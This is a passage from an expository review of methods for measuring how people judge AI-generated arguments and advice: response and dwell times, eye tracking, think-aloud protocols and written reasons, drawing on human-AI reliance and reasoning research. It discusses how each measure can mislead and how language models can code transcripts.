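The officer's colleague rejected the speed-limit argument without opening a source, but the log still recorded about thirty seconds on the page. Software can record time for every argument a person reads, whether or not they click on anything. Dwell time is the time someone spends on a page, passage or item before moving on or answering. Response time usually covers a whole decision, from when the material appears until the answer. Short times support much firmer conclusions than long ones, though it is easy to read long times as careful thought and short times as carelessness.

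### Starting and stopping the clock

A recorded time depends on where the designer puts the two time stamps. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw a written explanation. The explanation appeared word by word, and timing started only when the last word was on screen. The gaps between words averaged about 62 milliseconds, so an 80-word explanation took about five seconds to appear. Someone reading at 240 words a minute would have read 20 words by then, so a recorded time of 15 seconds could mean 20 seconds of reading.

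Response time can also include actions unrelated to judging. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality "X-ray" display with a flat map. People took longer with the X-ray display, partly because they had to look around for the options. Without AI advice, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers subtracted the time each person needed to find two options. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people set a slider to show what they believed, saw an AI recommendation, and could then move the slider. Those who took longer after the advice revised their beliefs more often and by more, but the researchers warn against interpreting this causally, since moving a slider takes time. Similarly, if accepting an argument takes one click and rejecting it requires a typed reason, response times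 will make rejections look more thoughtful than they are.

Interruptions are harder to remove. A browser can record when a person switches to another tab, and an analyst can subtract the time away. But the person may have been reading email or the county's report, and subtracting time spent on the report would erase a verification check. Some analysts also discard long stretches without a mouse movement or key press, although a person reading a dense paragraph may not touch anything for a minute.

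Many researchers drop very long times. Marusich and colleagues removed every trial whose time was more than three standard deviations above that person's mean, 145 of 6,400 trials in all. With 20 trials per person, this rule can catch one long interruption, but it always misses two of equal length because they inflate the standard deviation so much that neither can be more than about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

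A few long times can pull an average well above the typical time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that decision times had a mean of 13.2 seconds and a median of 5.9. Like many researchers, they therefore analysed the logarithm of time. On a log scale, the step from 5 to 10 seconds is as large as the step from 50 to 100, and a difference between two average logs converts back into a ratio of times.

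Time measurements need a separate correction for text length, such as dividing by the number of words. In the same study, people spent 4.0 times as long on a decision when the AI gave its explanation in a paragraph as when it gave none. The ratio was 3.2 for a bar chart and 1.9 for coloured highlighting, although all three formats conveyed the same information. Without a correction for format, an analyst could easily conclude that people were reading more carefully when they only had more words to read.

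Even a well-cleaned time still mixes scrutiny of the argument with slow reading, difficult wording, confusion and distraction.

### The least time that reading takes

A short time supports one strong inference. Nobody can judge a text on its merits without reading it, and reading takes a minimum time:

minimum time = number of words / reading speed.

At 240 words a minute, a common speed for adults reading non-fiction, a 300-word argument takes 75 seconds to read. A person who accepts it after 10 seconds has had time to read about 40 words, so they did not base their acceptance on reading the argument. Even at 600 words a minute, reading it would take 30 seconds.

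A very fast verdict suggests that someone didn't evaluate the argument properly if they accepted it, but not if they rejected it. To accept an argument on its merits, a person has to read every step and find it good enough, whereas one bad step is enough to reject it. For example, if the AI's second sentence infers a cause from a single fall in injuries, someone can have a good reason to reject the argument after 10 seconds. A dashboard that flags all fast verdicts would therefore also flag some people who evaluated the argument well.

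A long reading time does not support a similar inference. The officer spent a minute and a half on the AI's argument, long enough to read about 360 words, and accepted it anyway. Her time shows only that she could have read the text.

Researchers in educational testing have used this kind of reasoning for two decades. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, wanted to identify students who were guessing rapidly on a test that did not count towards their grades. They set a threshold for each question based on its length: 3 seconds for questions under 200 characters, 5 seconds for those of 200 to 1,000, and 10 seconds for longer ones. A student's response-time effort is the share of questions on which they took at least the threshold time.

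These thresholds are deliberately low. A question of 1,000 characters has about 170 words and takes about 40 seconds to read, but a student who answers after 15 seconds still counts as having tried. Few people who tried fall below a low threshold, but many poor efforts pass it. The share of arguments on which a person passes such a threshold is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share they read properly.

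Goldhammer and Zehner's check is whether very fast answers are right only about as often as chance. This doesn't work when an AI supplies the answers, because a person who accepts them unread will be right as often as the AI is, which may be very often. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the AI was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%, and people who gave their final answer in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time. So high accuracy among fast answers isn't evidence that people read quickly and well. A better check is whether people who answer that fast accept sound and unsound items equally often.

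Spillner and colleagues also tested directly whether people read the explanations. In one case, they hid an instruction in the AI's explanation to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. All of them had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested, and the case was the easiest in the set, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent less than five seconds on 44.8% of their final decisions.

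A time threshold can't distinguish between participants if the interface makes everyone wait that long. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and every listing stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. Participants still overrode wrong advice only 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the display. Everyone had the same minimum, so the experiment can't show whether the wait helped.

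### Fast right answers and slow wrong ones

Psychologists who study reasoning have tested more directly whether slower answers are better. Much of their work uses the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. On the traditional account, people who answer correctly think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves, so correct answers should take longer.

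Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, asked people for an immediate answer to the bat-and-ball problem and then let them think again. Many of those who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had given it at once. The extra time did not produce their answer, though it may have helped them justify it.

The evidence is mixed. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016), in *The Time Course of Conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test*, recorded the path of the mouse cursor as people chose among several answers. People who chose the right answer tended to move towards the tempting wrong one first. Some people probably correct themselves, while others see the answer immediately, perhaps because they have met similar problems before. Either way, a fast answer to a short puzzle is poor evidence that the person failed to reason.

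Slowing down is not good evidence of success either. In *Conflict Monitoring in Dual Process Theories of Thinking*, De Neys and Glumicic (2008) gave people problems in which a stereotype conflicted with the numbers. In one, a researcher draws Jo at random from 996 women and 4 men, and Jo is an engineering student who likes loud music and beer. Most people said that Jo was probably a man. But they took longer over these problems than over ones where the stereotype and the numbers agreed, even when their answer followed the stereotype. De Neys and Glumicic interpret this as evidence that people detect the conflict without resolving it in favour of the numbers.

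Slowing of this kind is a sign of doubt, but it doesn't show what the reader decides. A reader may sense that something is wrong with an AI's argument, spend longer on it, and still accept it. These puzzles are also only a few lines long, and each contains one conflict that the experimenter built in. In a 300-word argument, a brief hesitation at the bad step could easily go undetected because readers also slow down for other reasons.

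### Time spent on AI advice

When people work with an AI, much of the variation in how long they take comes from whether the AI agrees with them. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They saw a student's record, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. In like-for-like comparisons, the final choice took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

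Spending less time on conclusions one already agrees with is sensible for making good decisions quickly, since agreement between two fairly accurate judges is good evidence. It is a worse habit for judging arguments, because a reader who already believes that lower speed limits prevent injuries would spend the least time on an argument for that conclusion, however bad the argument is.

Agreement between person and AI also distorts the relation between time and accuracy. People who gave their final answer in under two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than people who took over 20 seconds (66.8%). Slow answers were probably less accurate because people took longer when they disagreed with the AI, and those cases are harder to get right. The difference doesn't show that thinking longer made people less accurate. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time. If the AI's errors were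 independent of people's, the answer was right in about 84% of the cases where they agreed. Where they disagreed, people switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, which left them with about 55% correct. These estimates imply an overall accuracy of 72%, close to the observed 72.3%.

Longer times can also accompany poorer judgment when the material itself slows people down. Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasively the AI explained its predictions. People took longest over the extremely persuasive explanations, although these were about as long as the others. Those people were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Someone who measured only time might have concluded that the most persuasive explanations made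 people think hardest. The analysis of times was exploratory and the times varied widely, so the slowing needs replication.

Time is also a weak measure of effort. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 people do short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarizing an article, either alone or with GPT-4o. Another 401 people only predicted how long such tasks would take. The "speedup illusion" is that people expected the AI to save time, but on average the tasks took about as long with it as without it. Work with the AI took almost a minute longer than people had predicted.

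The AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Across tasks, time and reported effort correlated at only 0.26, so differences in time accounted for about 7% of the variation in effort (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Two people who spend the same time on an AI's answer may therefore put in very different amounts of effort.

Yu and colleagues also divided the time spent with the AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and the time after the reply arrived. This split is much more informative than the total because only the last part can include evaluation. The wait averaged under three seconds, and people spent about as long on their prompts as on the replies.

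The task closest to judging an argument was an exception. Participants had to construct an argument with the same logical form as a given one, and spent 114 seconds longer on GPT-4o's reply than on writing their prompts. The replies tended to be long and full of logical notation, and one participant complained that the explanation was getting "a bit abstruse". Much of the extra time probably went on working out what the AI meant, though in a log it would look like scrutiny. The study can't show whether longer reading led to better answers, because the researchers removed incorrect and careless answers before the analysis.

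### Short, medium and long reasoning

One experiment is relevant to how people judge AI arguments of different lengths, although it did not record reading time. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser critical-thinking test, which employers often use. An item might ask whether a statement rests on a certain assumption or whether a conclusion follows. Participants saw GPT-5's step-by-step analysis and yes-or-no conclusion, then judged whether the output was correct.

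Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning alone. The texts ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. Their statistical model gives these estimates:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct outputs | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Rejected wrong outputs | 25% | 54% | 31% |
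| 95% interval for rejecting wrong outputs | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| Gap between accepting correct and wrong outputs | −4 points | 35 points | 10 points |

People were best at distinguishing correct from incorrect outputs when the texts were medium-length. General scepticism can't explain this, since they also accepted correct outputs slightly more often at that length. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length texts give readers enough structure to engage with without overwhelming them.

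That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The seven wrong outputs were spread over three lengths, so each estimate rests on two or three items, and one obvious error could produce the peak. No item appeared at more than one length, so the medium group may simply have contained easier errors. The intervals also overlap.

The location of the errors also matters, because a reader could catch one by noticing that the last line contradicted the analysis above it. Some did, including one who wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Comparing a conclusion with its reasoning is part of judging an argument, but it is easier than finding a bad step within the reasoning. At 240 words a minute, the texts would take about 10 to 38 seconds to read. Friedman and colleagues recommend logging dwell time in future work because they could not separate the effect of more text from the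 effect of more time spent on it.

### Where people look

Gaze data can narrow down what happened during a long response time. An eye tracker is a camera system that estimates where on the screen a person is looking, often 60 times a second. Software groups these estimates into fixations, when the eyes rest, and saccades, the jumps between them. An analyst then outlines areas of interest, such as the AI's advice and the evidence, and adds up the fixations in each.

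An analyst can use these data to distinguish reading from looking away, and time spent on the evidence from time spent on the advice, but not to determine why someone looked. People look longer at difficult text as well as at suspicious text, and some participants in the control-room experiments had the contradicting data open but still missed the contradiction.

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how much people looked at an AI's suggestion. Participants saw a picture of a structure made of coloured cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. After they filled in four squares, the AI's suggested grid appeared. For one group the AI was always right, for another it made one small mistake in four of the ten rounds, and for a third it got about half the squares wrong overall. The researchers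 analysed 347 rounds from 35 people.

The larger the share of looking time people spent on the AI's grid, the more closely their final grids matched it. The correlation was 0.19, so gaze accounted for under 4% of the variation in agreement, although Cao and Huang call the correlation strong. A person might also look at the suggestion for a long time to compare it square by square with their own answer. If the suggestion is right, they will agree with it after judging it independently.

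The share of time people spent looking at the AI's suggestion also did not differ significantly with the AI's quality, although they matched 98% of the squares when the AI was perfect and 55% when it was poor, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. In a second analysis of these data, *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) found that the AI's accuracy affected how much a person's agreement varied from round to round, but had no significant effect on how much their gaze at its suggestion varied. With only 35 people, either analysis could have missed a modest difference.

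Gaze on the evidence may be a better sign of independent evaluation than gaze on the advice. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for people who monitor drones with the help of AI alarms. The model uses gaze patterns associated with verifying an alarm, and it distinguished appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance. It also worked in a second study, which has not been shown for most gaze measures. An operator can verify an alarm by looking at the scene, but a reader checking an inference may have nowhere in particular to look and may do it best while looking away from the text.

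*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of gaze under correct and wrong advice. Its 54 participants judged 12 factual claims as true or false, each with supporting evidence on the same screen. They saw no AI advice for four claims, correct advice for four, and advice that the researchers had reversed for the other four. Because there were only two possible answers, their accuracy shows how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 77% of correct advice and 18% of wrong advice.

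Participants looked at the evidence more when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, and they looked at it most when there was no advice. A mismatch between advice and evidence may have made them read further, or a match may have let them stop early. In either case, how much they read depended on whether the advice was correct, as independent evaluation requires.

However, this average difference did little to help predict which decisions were right. Sun and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict from a person's gaze whether their decision was correct, and tested each on people whose data it had not been trained on. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time, but participants were also right on about 79% of the claims, so a model that ignored gaze and always predicted "correct" would have done as well. The researchers nevertheless take the result as evidence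 that gaze carries robust information.

A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct decision above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these models scored between 0.49 and 0.62 when the researchers pooled all the claims. The gaze pattern that went with correct decisions also seemed to depend on whether the advice was correct. In one model, gaze at the advice mattered more when the advice was correct, and gaze at the evidence mattered more when the advice was wrong. This shift is only suggestive because the models predicted so poorly. If it is real, an analyst would have to know whether the advice was correct before interpreting the gaze.

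### Slowing on flawed items

Total time doesn't distinguish someone who reads everything slowly from someone who slows down where there is a flaw. A more useful measure compares each person with themselves:

slowing on flawed items = mean log time on unsound items − mean log time on sound items.

A slow reader scores no higher than a fast one, because reading everything at half the speed adds the same amount to both averages. The hypothetical readers below each spend four minutes on four arguments of equal length.

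| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument 1 | 50 s | 30 s |
| Sound argument 2 | 70 s | 50 s |
| Unsound argument 1 | 70 s | 60 s |
| Unsound argument 2 | 50 s | 100 s |
| Total | 240 s | 240 s |
| Mean log time, sound | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| Mean log time, unsound | 4.08 | 4.35 |
| Slowing on flawed items | 0 | 0.69 |

With natural logarithms, a slowing of 0.69 means Reader B took about twice as long on the unsound arguments (e^0.69 ≈ 2). Reader A's times vary too, but not with soundness. If the arguments had different lengths, the analyst would use seconds per word instead.

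The score depends on knowing which arguments are flawed. A designer who sees only that Reader B spent 100 seconds on an argument can't tell whether it was unsound or just difficult. The same problem can arise in an experiment if the flawed arguments are harder to follow, because everyone will slow down on them. The best remedy is to write a sound and an unsound version of each argument, matched in length and wording, and to show each reader only one version.

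The score also takes many items to estimate precisely. In the data from Spillner and colleagues, log times had a residual standard deviation of about 0.70 after the model accounted for differences between people, cases and types of explanation. With that much noise, a score from two items of each kind has a standard error of 0.70, so Reader B's 0.69 could easily be chance. For someone who reads 100 arguments, five of them flawed, the standard error is 0.32. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 99 arguments of each kind.

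Evidence is mixed on whether people slow down when they detect an error. In the first control-room experiment, only the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had slowed down. In the Theta experiment, people rejected self-contradictory explanations more often without taking significantly longer.

People can also slow down on flawed items without evaluating any reasoning. Suppose readers take longer whenever an AI contradicts their first guess, by the amount that Spillner and colleagues found. The readers' first guesses were right 65.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion would contradict them 65.5% of the time and a right one 34.5%. That alone would make them about 21% slower on wrong suggestions than on right ones, a score of 0.19.

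This slowing reflects something the person knows when the question is factual, but for arguments it may only reflect whether they like the conclusion. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but its conclusion is true, so a reader who slows down only at surprising conclusions will not slow down for it. Researchers can control for this by using equal numbers of believable and unbelievable conclusions in both the sound and the unsound arguments. Readers who respond only to the conclusion should then score about zero.

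## Thinking aloud and written reasons

Reading times can show that someone slowed down at the causal step of an argument, but not why. To find out why, researchers can ask people to talk as they read. A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of the thoughts a person says aloud while doing a task, and a written reason is a justification the person gives with the verdict or after it. In both, a person can name the flaw in an argument, which clicks and reading times can't show. But people can also talk at length without evaluating anything, and can give reasons that had nothing to do with their verdict.

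### From speech to scores

The handbook *The Think Aloud Method* divides the practical work into setting, instructions, warming up, prompting, recording and transcription. The instruction should ask for thoughts, not reasons. In a study of people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues told participants to "try to say everything that comes to your mind". Participants usually practise on an easy task first, because talking to oneself in front of a stranger takes some getting used to. If they fall silent, the researcher reminds them to keep talking and otherwise says little. Someone then transcribes the recording and divides it into segments, often one idea each. Coders assign each segment to a category from a written scheme.

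Below, an invented reader thinks aloud about the AI's argument for extending the lower speed limit.

| Utterance | Code | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Eighteen percent, wow, okay." | Reaction | Nothing about the argument |
| "So injuries fell after the change, and no other rule changed." | Restates the premises | She took them in |
| "Yeah, that sounds right." | Fluency | The text read smoothly |
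| "Sorry, let me read that again." | Effort | Doubt, or a lapse of attention |
| "But say it was a mild winter. You'd get fewer crashes anyway." | Builds a counterexample | She can see how the premises could be true and the conclusion false |
| "So you can't pin it on the limit unless other towns didn't drop." | Names the step that fails | She found the flaw and knows what evidence would settle it |
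| "Anyway, slower is safer." | Agrees with the conclusion | Nothing about the argument |

Restating a premise is the weakest of the three signs of evaluation, since people also paraphrase what they are about to accept. The counterexample and the named step are much stronger, but only if the reader doesn't produce them for every argument. Someone who says "that's just a correlation" whenever she sees a statistic is only showing general scepticism. A fair score therefore subtracts the flaws she claims to find in sound arguments, such as a version in which injuries did not fall in the neighbouring towns:

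flaw naming = share of unsound arguments in which the reader names the flaw − share of sound arguments in which the reader names a flaw that isn't there.

Two coders should score the segments separately and without knowing the verdict. A coder who knows that the reader rejected the argument may hear doubt in "let me read that again". Raw agreement between coders looks too good when a code is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 segments as naming a flaw, and six of these are the same. They agree on 92 segments in all, but coders who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

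κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

### Saying and explaining

The reason for not asking people to explain themselves comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. On their account, a person can report only what is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time, or what they can later retrieve from long-term memory. They distinguish three levels of verbalization:

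- Level 1: saying words that are already in mind, such as the digits in a piece of mental arithmetic;
- Level 2: putting into words something held in another form, such as an image;
- Level 3: doing further work before speaking, such as picking out thoughts of one kind or working out a reason.

Levels 1 and 2 should leave the course of thought unchanged, although finding the words may slow it a little. Level 3 should change it, because explaining a thought requires people to attend to information and connections they might otherwise have ignored. A reader who is only thinking aloud might say "fell 18%, nothing else changed, so it's the limit." If the researcher asks why she accepts the argument, she has to connect the premises to the conclusion, and may notice for the first time that she can't. An interface that requires a reason before acceptance can therefore record evaluation that wouldn't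 have happened without the requirement.

People have little to report about familiar tasks. Ericsson and Simon argue that as people practise something, the intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory. The officer's colleague, who has seen many bad causal arguments, might say only "no, doesn't follow", while a novice who struggles to reach the same verdict fills half a page. The amount someone says is therefore a poor measure of how well they judged.

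Ericsson and Simon also treat a "yes" to "did you use X as a subgoal?" as weak evidence, because a person could say it without remembering anything. Naming X in answer to an open question is stronger evidence, and mentioning X unprompted is stronger still. Similarly, a "yes" to "did you consider other causes?" is almost no evidence of how someone judged the speed-limit argument.

### Does talking change performance?

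Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. Fox, Ericsson and Best looked for it in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was r = −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a task that half of people solve, an effect of that size would lower the success rate by about 3 percentage points. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than silent ones, as the theory predicts. All kinds of verbal reporting tended to slow people down.

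Ericsson was testing his own theory, but other researchers later got a similar result. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Another 60 people played without instructions to talk. The talkers solved 49% of the problems and the silent group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.067). With only 60 silent players, the experiment was too small to show whether talking slightly lowered performance. Talkers also took longer (125 seconds versus 118). The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not change how people approached them.

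These results are reassuring about accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about the other traces. Thinking aloud lengthens response times, so the reading times of people who think aloud aren't comparable with those of silent readers. It could also lead people to check more sources without improving their accuracy. Readers who discuss an argument while a researcher listens can easily start justifying their thoughts instead of just reporting them, or may withhold an unpopular opinion, though neither is much of a risk in an arithmetic task like making 24.

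### Reasons made up afterwards

Reasons that people give after a decision face a more serious objection. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no access to what caused their judgments and instead report a plausible cause.

In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet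 they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a reader who accepts the speed-limit argument because she already favours lower limits may sincerely write that the figures convinced her, which is the same reason she would give if they had.

Ericsson and Simon reply that people in such studies have to guess because they are asked for information they never attended to. Shoppers had no reason to think about the position of the stockings. On this view, a bad question caused the failure, which doesn't discredit reports of what people had in mind at the time. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the related philosophical objection that critics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. For example, a shopper may know how she compared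 the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison.

Newer evidence also indicates that people know more about their decisions than the stocking experiment suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People were also more accurate about their own weights than observers who had seen all their choices, which is hard to explain if everyone is only applying a plausible theory.

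That is strong evidence against the broadest reading of Nisbett and Wilson. They did, however, allow that people report accurately when a cause is both noticeable and plausible, and nine listed attributes are both. People in the same studies were much less accurate about their method of choosing. The mental shortcuts they reported were significantly but weakly related to the ones they had probably used, with standardized coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27. A reader's account of how she judged an argument is probably more like a report of method than a list of weights.

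The dispute matters less when the aim is to establish whether a reader found a flaw. Ericsson and Simon point out that no researcher would just ask people to raise a hand when they had solved a problem, because reporting the solution is the best evidence of having found it. A reader who writes that injuries might have fallen everywhere has shown that she knows the flaw, whatever first made her reject the argument. But she may have found it only because somebody asked for a reason, so her note is weak evidence of her thinking beforehand. Reasons for accepting an argument give no such proof, since a reader can write "each step follows" as easily about a bad argument as about a good one.

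### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues ran their think-aloud study in June 2024, before the Theta experiment, to find out which features of an answer affect whether people rely on it. In Zoom sessions, sixteen people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves. They then attempted the same questions with a list of suggested follow-up prompts.

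In the first round, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence was slightly higher in the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 on a seven-point scale) than in the right ones (5.97).

Participants said explanations mattered a great deal to them. One said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". This participant was describing what persuades them, which isn't evidence that they evaluated the content. In the later experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

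Inconsistencies in ChatGPT's answers led two participants to question them. One was asked whether Tesla launched its first car before Dropbox was founded, and saw ChatGPT date the car to 2008 and then to 2006. This participant spent three more rounds verifying individual facts and reached the right answer. The other trusted ChatGPT less because it "doesn't answer these simple questions consistently", and submitted a different answer.

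Checking sources often helped too. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had first judged the answer correct found the error after checking sources. In 11 cases across both rounds, people gave a correct answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in seven of those they had checked sources. In four other cases, they checked sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

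The follow-up prompts changed people's confidence more often than their answers. People gave the same answer in both rounds in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, although a system that is wrong about Go boards might well repeat the error.

Across both rounds, ChatGPT provided sources in 47 cases, and participants checked them in 30 (63.8%). In the Theta experiment, the share was 25.8%. Kim and colleagues mention this difference when they warn that a think-aloud setting can change behaviour. Such reactivity may well explain part of the difference, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

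| | Think-aloud study | Theta experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Video call with a researcher, about an hour | Online questionnaire, about 15 minutes |
| Participants | 16, chosen for varied experience with AI | 308 from a paid research platform |
| System | ChatGPT, with unlimited messages | One prepared answer per question |
| Links | Often given only when the participant asked | Attached to half of the answers |
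| Questions | Three, including one in mathematics, each attempted twice | Eight factual questions, once each |
| Hints to check | Suggested prompts included a request for sources | None |

How the links appeared may matter most. Someone who has just asked for sources is likely to open them, whereas Theta's links appeared whether or not anyone wanted them. Most of the cases with sources (30 of 47) also came from the second round, after participants had seen the suggested prompts. When participants did not volunteer their thoughts, the researcher could ask what would give them more confidence in their answer. That question goes well beyond thinking aloud, and an obvious reply is "a source". To measure reactivity alone, a researcher would have to give everyone the same task, randomly assign them to talk or stay silent, as in the Game of 24 experiment, and compare clicks.

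### Do the words go with better verdicts?

Few studies code what people say or write about sound and unsound arguments and then relate it to their verdicts. The closest evidence comes from puzzles and factual questions. *Methods For Arguer Reconstruction Of Arguments* (1998) adapted think-aloud methods to get people to reconstruct arguments, which is a different task from catching unsound ones.

Think-aloud research on a verbal version of the cognitive reflection test offers some support for coding utterances. Most people who answered correctly had reflected aloud, and most people who gave the tempting wrong answer had not. As with the other puzzles, the result may not apply to long arguments.

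There is also some evidence on written remarks in the Theta experiment, where participants could write a follow-up question that they would like to ask. Kim and colleagues report how often people did so when they agreed and disagreed with Theta, and these acceptance rates follow from their figures:

| | Wrote a follow-up question | Wrote none |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 68% | 79% |
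| Accepted wrong answers | 62% | 87% |
| Gap | 6 points | −8 points |

People who wrote a question accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, so part of the pattern is general scepticism. But their acceptance was 25 points lower for wrong answers and only 11 points lower for right ones, and d′ was also higher for those who wrote something (0.17 against −0.33). Questions were most common after answers with no explanation or links, where people were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the mix of answers doesn't account for the result. Careful people may write more, and some may have written their question after making up their minds.

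Few of the questions were evaluations. Of the 200 that Kim and colleagues coded, 61% asked about related content (such as the best season to dive at a sunken city), 28.5% requested sources or explanations, and 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement. Most of the doubters gave no specific reason ("Are you sure?"), and only 1.5% of all the questions pointed out a contradiction in Theta's explanation. One participant identified the exact step that failed, writing that 213 isn't two-thirds of 430. The published analysis does not relate each kind of question to the verdicts, so it can't show whether people who named a flaw judged better than people who asked for more information.

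Wurgaft and colleagues found that players of the Game of 24 voiced more arithmetic operations on problems they failed than on ones they solved, partly because a solved problem ended at once and a failed one ran for the full three minutes. On problems that could be solved only by division, 47% of the people who failed never tried dividing. The absence of division from their transcripts explains their failure better than the number of operations they tried. Similarly, a reader evaluating an argument might discuss the 18% figure at length and never mention another possible cause.

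### Transcripts coded by language models

Coding speech by hand is slow, so classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants. Wurgaft and colleagues automated most of the coding. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the player had considered. A program then checked each graph for mistakes, such as impossible arithmetic, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

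To test the coding, two of the researchers each spent about eight and a quarter hours coding 50 trials by hand. At that pace, all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven models they tried, finished in under two hours for $74. Every model agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the graphs were often similar. Newer models would probably do better.

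Some problems would remain even with a better model. Of the 6,400 trials, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the software reminded quiet players to talk. Whisper tends to output stock phrases such as "Thank you" when it receives silence, so the researchers had to filter out words that nobody had said. The coding model also saw the answer each player had submitted. A study of whether traces predict good judgment should hide the answer from the coder, because seeing a correct answer may bias how it codes the transcript. Results can also depend on which model does the coding. Players who worked backwards from a single subgoal solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for those who set none, but this pattern was weaker or not significant when two other models did the coding. Those models made more errors, so Claude's coding may be the correct one.

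Arguments would be harder to code than arithmetic. A program can confirm that six times four is 24, but not that a mild winter is a good counterexample. A human or machine coder would need a written description of the argument's flaw and of the objections that deserve credit.

Language models can apply such a scheme consistently when its categories are clear. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave when users push them, had six models code 198 transcripts that had not been used to write the codebook's examples. The models agreed with the author's labels at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 under an earlier set of rules. But they were poor at predicting which categories human readers would agree on, so people still had to test the categories. High agreement with one person's labels also shows only that the models reproduce that person's reading.

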